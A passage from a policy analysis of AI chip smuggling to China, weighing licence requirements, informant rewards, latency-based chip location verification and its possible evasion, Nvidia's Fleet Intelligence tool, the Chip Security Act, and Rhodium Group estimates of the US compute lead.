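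Jensen Huang and others make a related argument about China itself. They think tighter controls would speed up China's own chip industry and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American computing power, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China.

Lost sales are the weakest of these objections while Nvidia's chips are scarce, though that could change if supply catches up with demand. Resentment is harder to measure but already evident. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the November rule risked "vilifying an entire region". His honest customers had passed background checks and now faced new compliance requirements, though he said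 he fully supported them if they got chips to the right people.

A worldwide licence would not single out any country, but it would impose the same delays on buyers in countries with no known smuggling. BIS already takes about two months to process an average application.

Chinese chips give buyers outside China an alternative, but so far a less powerful one. Smuggled B300 servers sell in China for several times their American price, which suggests that even buyers with easy access to Chinese chips badly want Nvidia's. A telecoms company in Jakarta that only needs to run finished models might be more willing to use Chinese chips.

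Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and not only because of smuggling. If so, a wider licence could catch more smugglers without slowing Chinese AI as much as Washington wants.

### Faster listings, better checks and paid informants

BIS could add companies to the Entity List sooner. This would have mattered for Megaspeed, which bought chips under one name for years while officials argued about listing it. It would matter much less for a front company that a smuggling network needs for only a few weeks.

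Sellers could also check their customers more thoroughly. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches company filings and other public records for hidden links to restricted firms. They rate such checks as moderately effective, but note that the checks can only screen a buyer before a sale, not monitor it afterwards. A front company whose local owner has no such links on record would probably pass.

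Stricter duties might achieve most if they applied to distributors, the wholesalers between manufacturers and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major ones, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which mostly supply many more small resellers. If distributors had to identify their resellers' customers, BIS could supervise a few large companies instead of hundreds of small ones. But these checks would miss smugglers who buy directly from a server maker, as Company-1 did.

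Rewards could prompt people who already know about a smuggling scheme to report it. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill, which then went to the House, would also protect informants from dismissal and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Former Commerce employees say investigators had leads but their superiors did not act on them, and the deadline might help with that problem.

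If BIS imposed the maximum fine of $100 million for an unlicensed $50 million order, the informant would get a reward of $10 million to $30 million. A warehouse worker who sees someone move new servers into plain boxes would have a strong reason to report it. But the reward comes only from fines that BIS collects, so the scheme would work best against manufacturers and their staff. It would also work better alongside a country-wide licence requirement, which makes fines easier to impose.

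### How a reply time limits a chip's distance

Location verification means checking where a chip is after it has been sold. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, compared several methods and found that timing how long a chip takes to reply looked most promising.

Each advanced AI chip holds its own secret cryptographic key, which it can use to prove its identity. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its key. The server measures how long this takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

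maximum distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore contacts a chip that should be in Johor and gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even a reply from the southern tip of Hainan, the Chinese island nearest to Malaysia, would take about 20. The server can therefore rule out mainland China and Hong Kong without relying on the owner's word.

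Although a fast reply can rule out China, a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is there. If the same chip took 40 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 4,000 km, which includes much of China, but it could also be in Johor on a congested network.

The check works better in places farther from China. Johor is far enough away that a verifier can accept fairly slow replies and still rule China out. Hanoi is only about 320 km from the Chinese city of Nanning, so a chip in Hanoi would have to answer a local server within about 3 milliseconds to show that it was not in Nanning.

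Even a perfect reply gives only a rough position. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two nearby data centres.

### What smugglers could do about it

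A smuggler can try to exploit the extra time the verifier allows for slow networks. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated chips that answered over an ordinary 5G mobile connection and found a gap of about 39 milliseconds between the fastest honest reply and the slowest one the verifier would have to accept. At 100 km per millisecond, a smuggler could in theory hide almost 3,900 km of extra fibre in that gap, enough to reach Shenzhen from Singapore. With a custom 5G radio inside the chip's package, the gap fell to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 km. Both results come from simulations, and nobody sells such a chip.

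The simplest defence is to put trusted servers close to the data centres and connect them by cable, so that honest replies are fast and the verifier can set a strict time limit. Repeating the check also helps. Rajaraman and colleagues set their limit so that an honest chip would fail about one check in 1,000, and flagged a chip only if it failed at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. If the failures are independent, this wrongly flags an honest chip in about one in a million runs of 1,000 checks.

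Avellar and Grunewald describe other ways to cheat. A smuggler could use fast private fibre to make a distant chip seem closer than ordinary internet speeds would suggest, or take control of one of the trusted servers. Private fibre cannot carry signals faster than light, so the first method works only against a verifier who assumes every connection is slow. A corrupted server is more dangerous because it can report any response time.

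Smugglers can also unplug the chips. Burga argues that this would alert BIS, because a chip that had responded every month would stop responding. That is an improvement, since BIS may now learn nothing until a serial number turns up in Shanghai. But BIS wouldn't know where the chip had gone, or whether it had just broken.

The method has a larger weakness: it cannot locate servers before they are installed, because they must be running to respond. In most of the large known schemes, the servers went to China without running in the transit country. Location checks would reveal such a diversion only if someone expected the servers to come online by a certain date and noticed that they had not.

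Location checks also don't identify who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Johor that passes every check, so the checks help against smuggling but hardly at all with remote access.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In 2025, Nvidia introduced location software that data centres could choose to install. It estimates where a chip is from the time the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The software does little against smugglers because they don't have to install it.

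On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says the free tool monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is a small number for this purpose, because Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000.

Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or which chips it covers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing. The signed replies reportedly work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, which would leave out H100s and H200s. Rajaraman and colleagues also note that the operator runs the software and can disable or remove it. A front company posing as a telecoms firm or research institute might not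 count as a neocloud.

Even so, the requirement could be useful if Nvidia refuses to supply more chips to companies whose machines stop reporting. Rudometkin said his company would gladly promise to install the software if that helped its customers in the region get approval.

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from Nvidia's policy into a legal duty. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. The bill as introduced would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, re-export or transfer abroad, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would also have to report diversion and tampering to BIS.

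The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. By November the Senate had included it and two other chip bills in its version of the annual defence bill, although the administration had not endorsed them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put all three into the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for decades. If it does so in December and the final text keeps the 180-day deadline, the requirement would begin around the middle of 2027.

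Of the three bills in the package, the Chip Security Act is the one relevant to smuggling. The AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act deal mainly with licensed sales, remote access and chipmaking equipment, and Schneider says in *Jensen Returns* that they don't address smuggling.

The semiconductor industry long opposed chip tracking. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called it untested and possibly infeasible, Eastland reports, but in December Nvidia was promoting its own tracking tool. Nvidia has also objected to back doors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch. The bill also does not mandate a particular technology, and a company could use regular on-site audits for data centres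 cut off from the internet.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* objects on more practical grounds that controls built into chips could slow them down or make foreign buyers distrust American products, and that rival suppliers could then present themselves as neutral. It compares such chips to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry about American control through its software. The comparison fits a chip that Washington could switch off better than one that only answers a timed message, though a buyer in Jakarta may not trust that distinction.

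### What could be ready within a year

Avellar and Grunewald's September 2026 paper compares ten ways to check chips or their owners, and favours those that need few BIS staff. These are the six that check location:

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Smugglers can forge papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Expensive, and dummy servers may fool a careless inspector |
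| Fixed cameras | Medium | AI can fake a live video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Staff can stage the scene |
| Random return requests | High | Needs a registry and trained staff |
| Timed replies | High | Blind until the chips are running |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, not field-trial results. The costs they cite for timed replies are low, at under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network of trusted servers. Even $12.5 million is about a tenth of BIS's 2026 enforcement budget, and the chipmakers could pay it.

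Under random return requests, the least familiar idea, BIS would pick a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or similar office, where staff would examine it and send it back. The disruption would be small. One American computing centre already replaces about 0.45% of its A100s and H100s each year because of faults, a rate that would mean 45 replacements for a company with 10,000 chips. As with an inspector's random picks, about 60 requests would probably catch a company that had sent 5% of its chips to China.

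Unlike timed replies, return requests work on chips still in their boxes. The deadline is less convincing, because a courier can fly from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon. A network that still controlled its chips might bring one back in time, but this would be much harder if it had sold them to a dozen customers around China, especially if the requests were repeated.

Stronger measures would take longer. Some researchers want chips that stop working when they fail a check, as in the design by Rajaraman and colleagues. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 such mechanisms and cites an estimate that limits built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. Ansari also points out that export controls rely on someone being able to check a buyer after the sale but provide no way to do so.

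### Making verification a condition of a licence

A licence requirement forces the buyer to come forward before the sale, while location checks keep track of the chips afterwards. BIS can already attach conditions to its licences under a 2018 law, Burga notes, so it would not have to wait for the Chip Security Act. For the cloud company in Johor that wants 100 B300 servers, a conditional licence could work like this:

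1. The company gives BIS the address of its building and agrees to location checks. The manufacturer adds the serial number of every chip when it ships.
2. Within, say, 90 days of delivery, every chip has to answer a trusted server in Singapore quickly enough to rule out China.
3. The checks continue every month, and BIS or an auditor compares the chips that answer with those on the licence.
4. If some chips stay silent, the company has to explain why and show them on video or send in a sample. BIS approves no further orders until it has done so.

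The 90-day limit matters most because it deals with the excuse that missing servers are still in storage. In Megaspeed's case, BIS could have seen within months of each delivery which chips had never responded to a check. Officials would still have had to find out whether these chips were in a warehouse or in China, but they could have asked about only those chips instead of counting every one, and stopped the next delivery while they investigated. But if the checks worked only on Blackwells, they would have covered just over half of Megaspeed's imports.

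BIS tried this once, in the Diffusion Rule. A company that wanted a standing authorisation for data centres in a particular country had to be able to verify that its chips had not left that country, and BIS named timed replies as one method. Burga calls this the most concrete example of a conditional export control. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule abolished the authorisation along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

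Conditions can also reward honest buyers. Burga proposes easier terms for chips with approved security features, to give chipmakers a reason to build them in. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough, and all the major American cloud providers now meet that standard. In October 2025 Cotton suggested priority customs clearance in Malaysia for chips with anti-diversion features, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025). A quicker decision from BIS would probably help a company more than faster customs clearance if its bank will not lend until the chips have a delivery date.

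A licence condition applies only where BIS requires a licence, so a front company in India would avoid both. The Chip Security Act would close much of that gap by requiring checks on exported chips wherever they went. With the Act in force, the five-country rule would matter less as a barrier and more as a way to examine buyers where the risk is highest. Chips that smugglers buy inside the United States and export under a false label could still escape the checks, unless manufacturers put the feature needed for them in every chip they make.

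### How much could firm enforcement achieve?

Rhodium Group estimates that a much tougher US policy could raise the American lead in computing power in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. The estimate compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. The higher figure assumes that the US government cracks down on smuggling and remote access and stops licensing H200 sales to China.

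If American computing power is the same in both cases, doubling the lead means Chinese companies have half as much. Rhodium gives one figure for all three measures together, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from smuggling.

Even with a breakdown, the share is hard to work out because the effect of removing smuggled chips depends on whether rented chips are removed first. ChinaTalk estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which 452,000 were smuggled and about a million rented. If the American lead starts at 6 times, removing only the smuggled chips raises it to 7.1 times, a gain of 1.1. Removing the rented chips first raises it to 9.3 times, and then removing the smuggled chips raises it to 12.4 times, a gain of 3.1, which is nearly three times as large.

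This calculation also removes every smuggled chip, whereas enforcement in 2027 would mostly stop new ones from arriving. And it ignores the likelihood that some companies would turn to smugglers if they could no longer rent. Rhodium's scenario assumes that enforcement works, so it cannot show whether a five-country licence, a worldwide one or location checks would work best.

The results for 2030 bear more directly on Huang's argument that controls help Chinese chipmakers. Rhodium compares firm enforcement with a "transactional" policy, in which Chinese companies rent American computing power through large US cloud providers. This is the American lead in each case:

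| Policy | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Firm enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given growth in Chinese output, firm enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But if the controls turned slow growth into fast growth, the lead would be fivefold under either policy, and the United States would have given up the sales without gaining a larger lead. The controls are unlikely to account for the whole difference in growth, because China has been trying to build its own chip industry for years regardless of them. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.
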